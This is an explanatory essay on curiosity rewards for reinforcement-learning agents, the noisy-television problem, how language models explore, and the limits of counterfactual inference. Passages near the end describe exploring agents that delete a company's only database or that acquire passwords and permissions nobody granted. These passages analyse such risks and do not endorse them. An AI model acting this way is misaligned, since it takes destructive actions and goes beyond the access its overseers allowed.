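A model that predicts planets' orbits would learn more from data on a spacecraft firing its engine than from more orbits, but an agent rewarded only for its task isn't rewarded for finding such a case. Researchers therefore give some agents internal rewards, often called curiosity or intrinsic motivation, which depend on what the agent learns or can control.

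### Four internal rewards

The simplest approach rewards an agent for being surprised. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built an agent that predicts the result of each action and earns its prediction error:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is what the agent sees next, φ summarises it as a list of features, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. With no other reward, the agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

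Learning progress, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, instead rewards improvement:

r = log p_new(s′ | s, a) − log p_old(s′ | s, a)

The agent takes action a in state s and sees s′. The reward compares how well its model predicts s′ before and after learning from this experience.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use a third reward, based on disagreement between networks. They train five networks to predict the results of the agent's actions, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions, so the agent seeks out actions whose results the networks predict differently.

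Empowerment rewards control. It is the greatest mutual information between an agent's actions A and the states S′ that follow:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A light switch offers one bit of empowerment, and a dimmer with eight reliable settings offers three. A dial that sets the brightness at random offers none, however much the brightness varies. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore moves to situations that give it control.

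### The noisy television

Using prediction error as a reward has a well-known flaw. An agent rewarded this way may watch a television showing static forever, because each new picture is unpredictable. The other rewards give the agent less reason to keep watching. Learning progress stops because no model can improve at predicting static. Disagreement fades because all the networks learn to predict the same average picture. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions do not affect the screen.

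Pathak and Agrawal's team tried to keep prediction error as the reward but remove the noise from it. They trained the features φ so that another network could tell from two consecutive views which action the agent had taken. Leaves moving in the wind carry no information about the agent's action, so the features can leave them out. But this fails when the agent's own actions produce the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a noisy television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

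Rewarding novelty causes a similar problem. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random signal to one room of a four-room maze. An agent with a novelty reward spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent that practised reaching a goal. The effect on performance was smaller. The noise lowered the novelty-rewarded agent's success rate by about 11% and the other agent's by about 8%.

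An agent that seeks learning progress avoids noise, but learning progress is harder to measure. The 2017 paper reported that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) presents one, which compares the current model with a running average of its earlier versions. In a simulated 3D environment, an agent using this method learned a better model than agents using disagreement or novelty.

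However, progress need not be useful. An agent that memorises a telephone directory improves with every page.

### What each reward would choose

Suppose an agent considers three causal graphs equally likely: X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. It knows that each variable copies its cause 80% of the time. It can set Y to 1, set X to 1, or just watch. The table shows how the expected rewards for one trial differ. Surprise, a common form of prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it saw. Disagreement is the variance among three predictors, one for each graph.

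| Choice | Surprise (bits) | Learning progress (bits) | Disagreement | Information gained about the graph (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Y | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.040 | 0.13 |
| Set X | 1.69 | 0.11 | 0.027 | 0.06 |
| Watch | 2.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for learning progress or disagreement favours setting Y, which is the most informative experiment. If it is rewarded for surprise, it favours watching, even though watching cannot distinguish the graphs at all, since three variables that vary by themselves are less predictable than two that do and one that the agent has set.

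Disagreement works here only because each predictor represents a different graph. Networks trained on observations alone would all learn that Y is usually 1 when X is 1. They would make the same prediction when someone sets X to 1, and they could all be wrong. An agent that treats observing X and setting X as the same may therefore have no curiosity about what setting X does to Y, which is the question at issue in the causal critique.

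Empowerment depends on the agent's situation, so suppose the controls for X and Y are in different rooms. If we count only effects on the other two variables, Y's control offers 0.28 or 0.46 bits, depending on the graph. X's control offers 0.28 bits under the first graph and none under the others. An agent that maximizes empowerment would go to Y's room, but it would stay there even after it had identified the graph. If a third room contained a dimmer that the agent already understood completely, the agent would go there instead.

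### Training agents to gather information

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that expected surprise is the sum of two parts:

expected surprise = information gain + unavoidable noise

In the table, setting Y yields 0.13 bits of information and 1.63 bits of noise, while watching yields 2.44 bits of noise.

They then trained policies on a reward with less of this problem. First they trained a transformer to predict the results of random trials from a record of earlier ones, and froze its weights. They then rewarded the policy for each observation according to how much that observation improved the transformer's predictions of all later results, compared with its predictions when the observation was hidden. The transformer learns from the record in context, so measuring progress requires no retraining.

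One task was to estimate an unknown function by measuring it at chosen points, some of which gave much noisier readings. Policies trained to seek surprise did worse than choosing points at random. Policies trained on the new reward or on learning progress did as well as those trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate.

The code-breaking game Mastermind gave a similar result. With reliable feedback, all three rewards worked well. The researchers then had the game replace any peg of one particular colour with a random peg before scoring the guess. The policy trained on surprise now did worse than random guessing, while the other two remained effective.

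This is good evidence that training can teach an agent to choose informative experiments. But in all the tasks, each result depended only on the current trial and a fixed hidden fact. When the present state also affects the next one, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward based on a finite number of such predictions always equals information gain. Their own reward can then be higher than the information gain. For example, seeing where a randomly drifting ball is now helps predict where it will be next, even if the agent learns nothing new about how such balls move. They also warn that large foundation models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, so the method may not carry over directly to language model agents.

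### Experiments that isolate one property

An experiment can be informative without separating the possible causes of its result. If a robot pushes a block and the block does not move, the block may be heavy or the floor may be rough. Trying to lift the block would help distinguish these causes, because success depends mainly on the block's mass.

Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Curiosity*, reward agents for finding experiments of the second kind. The agent performs the same sequence of movements on many blocks and earns

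r = −L(O | M)

where O is the record of how the blocks moved, M is a model that sorts the records into two groups, and L is the length of the shortest description of O that uses M. The researchers argue that if causes act independently, results with a short description probably depend on few of them.

Without any other reward, simulated robots learned to grasp and lift blocks, which separated heavy blocks from light ones. They also learned a gentle push that rolled spheres but not cubes. The agent then repeated the search within each group to find another property. Learning similar behaviours from an external reward took about 2.5 times as much training as learning these through curiosity. The behaviours also gave the agent a head start on later tasks, such as lifting a block to a certain height. Giving the agent both rewards at once worked less well because they competed.

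The researchers supplied blocks of different masses, and the agent found a movement that revealed the difference, so the agent did not intervene on mass itself. If every heavy block had also been large, two groups would not have shown whether mass or size mattered. The procedure also takes twice as many experiments for each new property as for the one before, so the tenth alone takes 512.

### Control as a guide to causes

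In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that seeking control (empowerment) and learning causes support each other. They take X to cause Y if changing X would change Y. An agent that looks for actions with reliable and varied effects will therefore discover causes, and knowing those causes will give it more control. It could discover them without searching through every possible causal graph.

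Babies seem to enjoy control for its own sake. In experiments in the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, and three-month-olds learned to kick to make the mobile move. In a 2023 study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which shows them what difference kicking makes but gives them less movement to watch. Other babies kept turning their heads to switch on lights they barely looked at.

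Yiu and colleagues tested 80 children, aged five to ten, and 120 adults with three imaginary machines that changed the size of stars. One always produced the same size, one produced a size that matched the slot the star went into, and one produced sizes at random. The table shows how many in each group chose to keep the second machine, which offered both variety and control.

| Purpose | Children | Adults |
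|---|---|---|
| Making new things | 49% | 75% |
| Playing | 31% | 59% |

When the children chose a machine to play with, they divided almost evenly among the three. This weakens the case for empowerment as the main driver of children's curiosity, because nobody gives them a goal during play. The study shows more clearly that children can recognise and use control when they need it.

The theoretical argument also goes too far, because a more accurate causal model does not necessarily increase empowerment. Someone who learns that a treatment has no effect has a better model but no more control. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a formal link between causal models and empowerment. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) begins to address this gap with an agent that alternates between learning a causal structure and using it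 to find actions that give it control.

Evidence from a richer environment is mixed. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let adults and children play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without telling them its goals. People who achieved more had visited more varied states and had higher empowerment. Information gain was not consistently related to achievement, perhaps because people could score highly on it by trying many actions that did nothing.

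But the study measured information gain by counting how often a player had tried each action in each state, which is closer to novelty than to the information about a causal graph in the table above. The empowerment result may also partly reflect success, because the researchers added up empowerment across states, and players who collect more materials and tools reach more states in which their actions have effects.

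### How language models explore

Early language models often stopped exploring too soon. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave them bandit problems in which one of five options paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best option early on and never returned to it. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that encouraged exploration, asked for step-by-step reasoning and supplied the average payout of each option.

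In *EVOLvE* (2024), smaller models trained on demonstrations from a good bandit algorithm outperformed larger models without that training, but they still fell short of the best algorithms.

Bandit tasks have only a few options, whereas many real searches have thousands. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, to study a larger search. Only 3,452 of the game's 259,560 combinations work, about 1.3%. The table gives the average number of elements found in 500 trials.

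| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

Most of the models favoured elements they had seldom used. People and o1 also favoured elements likely to lead to more combinations, such as "human", which leads to 83 new elements, over ones like "alien", which leads to one. But knowledge of the world helps in the game, and perhaps so does knowledge of the game itself, which may appear in training text. The result shows that o1 searched well but doesn't establish that it learned the rules from its own trials.

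Pan and colleagues suggest that the weaker models decide too early. In Llama 3.1 70B, a signal for how rarely the model had used an element appeared early in its computation, and a signal for empowerment appeared much later. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because both signals appear before the model answers.

These models are old, and progress on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games shows that newer ones explore far better. But models can still stop early, as GPT-5-mini did in CausaLab when it left experiments unused.

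### Long, dangerous and empty searches

Curiosity gives an agent little guidance when it must do many things correctly before anything informative happens. Some jumps in Super Mario Bros. require the same action up to 12 times in a row. An agent choosing at random among its 14 actions would manage a particular run of 12 about once in 57 trillion attempts. An agent rewarded for learning progress cannot earn a reward for the jump until it has performed it, and its failed attempts may look too ordinary to suggest that the jump is possible.

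The four rewards also don't account for the harm a trial can do. An agent might learn a lot from deleting a company's only database. Empowerment offers some protection, because an agent that destroys its own tools loses options. But it also rewards an agent for acquiring passwords and permissions, whether or not anyone wants the agent to have them. Designers can add penalties for dangerous actions, but only for dangers they can describe in advance or the agent can predict.

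In other cases, trials are safe but nearly all of them are useless, as in Little Alchemy 2. An agent can narrow the search by using human knowledge. *SENSEI* (2025) trains an agent to estimate how interesting a situation is from the judgements of a model trained on images and text. The agent then explores more meaningful behaviour and learns later tasks quickly. But its estimates reflect what people find interesting, so it may neglect an experiment whose importance nobody has yet recognised.

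## Is acting enough to say what would have happened otherwise?

An agent that runs a trial sees what followed from the action it took, but not what would have followed in the same case from a different action. Choosing better experiments does not remove this limit, as a small example proves.

Suppose X is 1 if a patient takes a pill, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. Each patient also has a hidden trait U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In model A, Y equals U with or without the pill. In model B, Y equals U without the pill and the opposite of U with it.

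| Hidden trait | Model A, no pill | Model A, pill | Model B, no pill | Model B, pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the patients recover in every column. An agent that gave the pill to a million patients and withheld it from a million others would see about 50% of each group recover, whichever model was true.

Now take a patient who had no pill and did not recover. Would she have recovered with it? Bareinboim and colleagues write this question as

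P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The subscript marks the outcome she would have had if someone had set X to 1. The facts after the bar are what actually happened to her.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) describes the standard way to calculate the answer. We infer the hidden factors from what happened, change the action, and work out the new outcome with the same hidden factors. This patient's U must be 0, because she did not recover without the pill. With the pill, she would still have been ill under model A but would have recovered under model B. If a share q of patients follow model B and the rest follow model A, the probability that she would have recovered is q. The experiments are compatible with any value of q from 0 to 1.

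### What a perfect transition model leaves out

Nayebi uses the same pair of models to prove that even a perfect transition model does not, in general, determine counterfactuals. The two models give identical probabilities for the next state after each action, so an agent would make the same bets in both worlds. No test of its ability to reach goals could reveal which model it was using. To answer counterfactual questions, the agent would also need information about how the hidden factors link the outcomes of different actions.

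Nayebi makes an exception for deterministic environments, where the present state and the action determine the next state. An agent there has nothing hidden to infer, so if it knows the transition model, it can work out what any other action would have done. After losing a game of chess, for example, a player can go back to an earlier position and see where a different move would have led.

Whether an environment is deterministic can depend on what the agent observes, so better measurement can answer a counterfactual question that more trials alone cannot. For example, if a blood test revealed U, the agent could give the pill to patients with U = 0 and see whether they recovered, which would immediately distinguish the two models.

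### Bounds on necessity and sufficiency

Experiments often narrow the answer even when they do not settle it. Researchers have concentrated on three quantities, known as the probabilities of causation.

| Probability of | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Among cases where X and Y were both 1, the share in which Y would have been 0 if X had been 0 |
| Sufficiency | Among cases where X and Y were both 0, the share in which Y would have been 1 if X had been 1 |
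| Necessity and sufficiency | Among all cases, the share in which Y would be 1 with X at 1 and 0 with X at 0 |

If X causes Y in the two-variable record, setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 in 80% of cases, and setting X to 0 gives Y = 1 in 20%. Out of 100 cases, 80 would have Y = 0 with X set to 0, and 20 would have Y = 0 with X set to 1. Even if all 20 were among those 80, setting X to 1 instead of 0 would change Y from 0 to 1 in the other 60. The probability of sufficiency is therefore between 60/80, or 0.75, and 1.

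Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If x and y stand for X = 1 and Y = 1, x′ and y′ for X = 0 and Y = 0, and y_x for Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1, the probability of sufficiency lies between

max(0, (P(y_x) − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)) and min(1, (P(y_x) − P(x, y)) / P(x′, y′))

The formula combines P(y_x), which comes from an experiment, with a record of what happened when nobody intervened. For the pill, with half of the patients taking it regardless of U, the formula gives bounds of 0 and 1, so the data don't constrain the answer for an individual patient. If the pill cured 99% of patients and only 1% recovered without it, the lower bound would be about 0.99. Nayebi's exception is the limiting case, in which the two bounds are equal.

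These formulas apply to causes and effects with two values. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds for variables with more values.

### Assumptions about the equations

An assumption about how the hidden factors work can narrow an interval to a single number. The best-known such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that X never changes Y from 1 to 0. It rules out model B, in which the pill makes some patients ill. In the two-variable record, it fixes the probability of sufficiency at 0.75. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that experiments cannot determine the probability of necessity and sufficiency without an assumption like monotonicity.

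Another common assumption, called additive noise, is that hidden factors add the same amount to the outcome whatever the action. Suppose deliveries take 30 minutes on average by the motorway and 25 by the back road, and one delivery took 40 minutes by the motorway. If the driver set off ten minutes late, the back road would have taken 35 minutes. If there was a crash on the motorway, the back road might have taken the usual 25. Assuming additive noise gives 35 in both cases, however many deliveries the company has timed.

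Evidence can count against such assumptions but cannot confirm them. For example, monotonicity would be false if recovery were less common with the pill than without it in a randomised trial. But Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption that would generally allow experiments to determine counterfactual probabilities is statistically unverifiable, even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

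*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) concludes that counterfactual statements depend on the analyst's choices. This is right about the pill but too strong where the bounds are narrow. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) makes the same distinction in practice. Its list of possible studies of physical activity and diabetes includes the probability that activity is both necessary and sufficient for diabetes, but labels it an assumption rather than a trial that someone could run.

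*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) studies alternatives to monotonicity with simulated physical tasks. Two models of a robot may match on every movement a camera could record but differ on which hidden friction or contact produced a particular one. They may then give different predictions of what another action would have done. The paper's condition requires the models' hidden disturbances to correspond one to one, so that "the same episode" has the same meaning in both.

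### Replaying the same random events

A simulator can reuse the hidden factors, so nobody has to infer them. Dasgupta and her colleagues used a simulator this way to train agents on counterfactual rewards. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) applies the idea to questions about an AI agent's behaviour. An analyst can restore an earlier point in a simulated run, change one thing and see what the agent does.

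Saving the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws, may not be enough to show what would have happened if a simulated robot had taken a different route. Suppose the robot meets an extra obstacle on the new route, and the program picks the obstacle's size at random. That uses up a draw, so every later event gets a different number, and the weather may change even though the robot's route shouldn't affect it. To replay the simulation faithfully, the program has to attach each random number to a particular event.

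When no simulator is available, the paper relies on knowledge of similar agents. In its example, an unknown agent picks up a red reward when the right-hand gate is open. Someone who knows that agents of this kind each prefer one colour can predict that this one would also have gone for red if the left-hand gate had been open. The paper concludes that no meaningful counterfactual claim is possible without a suitable group of agents for comparison.

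Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same problem arises for their output. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) describes the choice of each word as a fixed calculation plus random noise. Its method infers noise that could have produced an observed text, then generates the text an altered model would have written with the same noise.

But different ways of using random numbers can give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.51 to one prompt and 0.49 to another, and a program lists the likelier answer first and picks it whenever its random number is below 0.51. A draw of 0.3 would then give "yes" for the first prompt and "no" for the second. With the Gumbel method, the same noise would nearly always give the same answer to both. If the real program saved its draws, an analyst can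 replay them. Otherwise, the Gumbel calculation relies on an assumption about the noise.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that noise attached to individual words ignores what the words mean, so it uses a summary of the action's meaning instead. It also gives a useful check on counterfactual predictions. Averaged over all individuals, they should match the results of an intervention on the population. Models A and B both pass, so the check can expose a bad method but can't be used to choose between these two models.

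### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities directly. In the greedy casino, a player could note which machine she was inclined to play and then play the other. She would then observe both the choice she would otherwise have made and the result of switching.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out how much acting can reveal about what would have happened otherwise. They assume that each individual can go through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, a patient's body cannot respond both to having a pill and to not having it from the same starting point. An experimenter can record the treatment a patient would have chosen together with the result of the treatment she received. If the two treatments differ, the experimenter cannot also record the result of the one she would have chosen,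 because her body would have to respond twice.

However, different mechanisms can receive different inputs. In the paper's example, one program screens college applicants for admission and another screens them for a scholarship. An applicant's name is the only clue to their race. The college wants to know whether someone it admits under one name would have received a different scholarship decision under another. It can show one name to the admissions program and another to the scholarship program, and record both decisions for the same applicant.

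In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the classifiers trained with ordinary interventional measures of fairness exceeded a 5% threshold for discrimination, while those trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed within it.

This design would fail if both screening programs used a single summary that an earlier program wrote and the summary depended on the name, because the earlier program would then have to process the same application twice with different names. According to Raghavan and Bareinboim's general rule, even with the fullest possible experimental control, an experiment can sample a combination of outcomes only if no variable, including those earlier in the causal chain, has to be under two different conditions at once.

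The assumption that each mechanism runs only once is more accurate for patients than for software. If the admissions program is deterministic, the college can submit the same application under two names and compare the decisions. If the program is random, the college can save the random numbers it draws for the first application and reuse them for the second. An agent that works on copies of software can therefore observe counterfactuals that no clinical trial could reveal, provided the copy includes everything that affected the original result.

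As in the casino, recording inclinations can improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a social media user who wants to stay within a daily limit while the platform exploits her hidden preferences. She succeeds on 65% of days if she follows her inclination to use her phone or computer, 70% if she chooses at random, and 75% if she takes her inclination into account. If she logs in on a random device to see which advertisements appear, and then chooses again, she succeeds on 80%. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, extend this approach to larger sets of actions and stress that a counterfactual can be mathematically defined without being available to an experimenter.

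### The limit of exact answers

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that if no possible experiment can sample a counterfactual quantity, then no combination of experiments and a causal graph can determine it exactly. The question about the untreated patient concerns such a quantity. The proof assumes nothing about the form of the equations, so assuming monotonicity or additive noise could still provide an answer.

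Experiments can still put bounds on such quantities. A player in the casino who has just lost on the machine she preferred may wonder whether she would have won on the other. Out of 100 players who prefer the same machine, 15 would win on it and 45 would win on the other. At most 15 of those 45 would win on both, so between 30 and 45 of them are among the 85 who would lose on the preferred machine. The chance that she would have won on the other machine is therefore between 35% (30/85) and 53% (45/85).

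With two options, recording inclinations adds nothing to these bounds, though it can help when there are three or more. Tian and Pearl's older formula already gives 35% to 53% from the casino's records and the inspectors' random trials alone. Those sources also imply the figure of 45 wins, because the overall rate on the other machine is 30% and players who prefer that machine win only 15% of the time on it. Raghavan and Bareinboim present bounds like these as tighter than those from ordinary records and experiments. They claim that their own formula for ordinary data is the best possible, but it gives a wider range here, 0% to 71%.

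### What a test of counterfactual reasoning must contain

Many "what if" questions put to language models are not about a particular case that has already ended. "How would a city change if petrol prices doubled?" is a question about an intervention. Asking for a sum in base 9 instead of base 10 tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules.

*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) includes questions that are counterfactual in the strict sense. In one, the model is given a short Python program that makes explicit random draws and keeps only some of its runs. Without running the code, the model must calculate the probability that the counterfactual outcome is 1 in those runs. This matches the standard calculation, which uses the facts to narrow down the hidden factors before changing the action.

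Even such a question may not show whether a model can reason about counterfactuals. The program in this example has a separate random draw for each combination of a variable's causes. In a system with only X and Y, the draw used when X is 0 would carry no information about the draw used when X is 1. A model could then answer correctly by reporting the probability under the intervention, without using what happened. In larger systems, what happened can still matter because it may give information about other variables.

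A more discriminating test would include pairs like models A and B. A language model that could only predict the effects of interventions would answer 0.5 for both, when the right answers are 0 and 1. The test would have to supply the equations, because no experiment on X could reveal them. A good score would therefore show that a language model can calculate counterfactuals from a known mechanism, but not that an agent could discover the mechanism by acting.

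### Blame, explanation and single failures

An agent that chooses actions for new cases often doesn't need counterfactuals. If each new patient has a new, unseen U and only the number of recoveries matters, the pill makes no difference under either model. Most repairs don't require counterfactuals either, because the agent only needs to know which change will work.

Counterfactuals matter to such choices when harm to one person does not cancel out a benefit to another. In model A the pill is useless, but in model B it cures half of the patients and makes the other half ill. A doctor might reasonably treat the two pills differently, although no trial of the kind described could distinguish them.

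Partial knowledge of what would have happened otherwise is sometimes enough to make a decision. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate an addiction counselling programme in which helping someone, harming someone and making no difference have different values. The average benefit of counselling everyone lies between −1.3 and 1.6, so it is unclear whether to offer it. For people who would not otherwise have received counselling, the average benefit lies between 5.7 and 11.6, and for everyone else it lies between −2.5 and −0.1. The programme should therefore counsel only the first group, even though nobody knows which individuals it would help.

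Blame usually depends on the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm that followed an action would not have happened without it. Suppose an agent updates a server on randomly chosen nights, and the server crashes on 5% of those nights and 2% of the others. If it crashes after an update, the probability that it would have kept running without the update is at least (5 − 2)/5, or 60%. That would satisfy a rule that assigns blame when the update more likely than not made the difference. If the server crashed on 3% of the other nights, the lower bound would be 40%, and the crash rates alone could not show whether the rule was satisfied. A log of which line of code failed might show it, because it reveals some of the causes of that particular crash.

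Explanations of AI decisions can run into the same limit. Raghavan and Bareinboim discuss a measure that compares what happened in a case with what would have happened if one factor had taken a different, typical value. This measure contains the probability of sufficiency, so even their most elaborate experiments cannot determine it exactly. A developer who can rerun the system with the same hidden inputs has a much easier task than an outsider who sees only its decisions.

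Counterfactuals can also help an agent learn from one experience. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* describes Alice, who joined one company and considers how she would have fared at another. She can use what her experience revealed about her circumstances instead of relying on her general, and probably imperfect, beliefs about companies. Similarly, an agent with a good model of its environment can replay one failure with several other actions and learn from each.

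How useful this is depends on whether the hidden factors last. If U is a permanent trait, a doctor can give the pill to the untreated patient next month and see whether she recovers, which turns the counterfactual into an ordinary prediction. If U changes at random every month, knowing what the pill would have done last month won't help the doctor treat her next time. Replaying a failure is therefore most valuable when its hidden causes may return but trying again is expensive or dangerous. An agent that has deleted a company's only database can't repeat the deletion to find out whether a confirmation prompt would have prevented it. But if the agent has kept its exact state and random draws, its developers can find out by replaying the failure on a copy with the prompt added.
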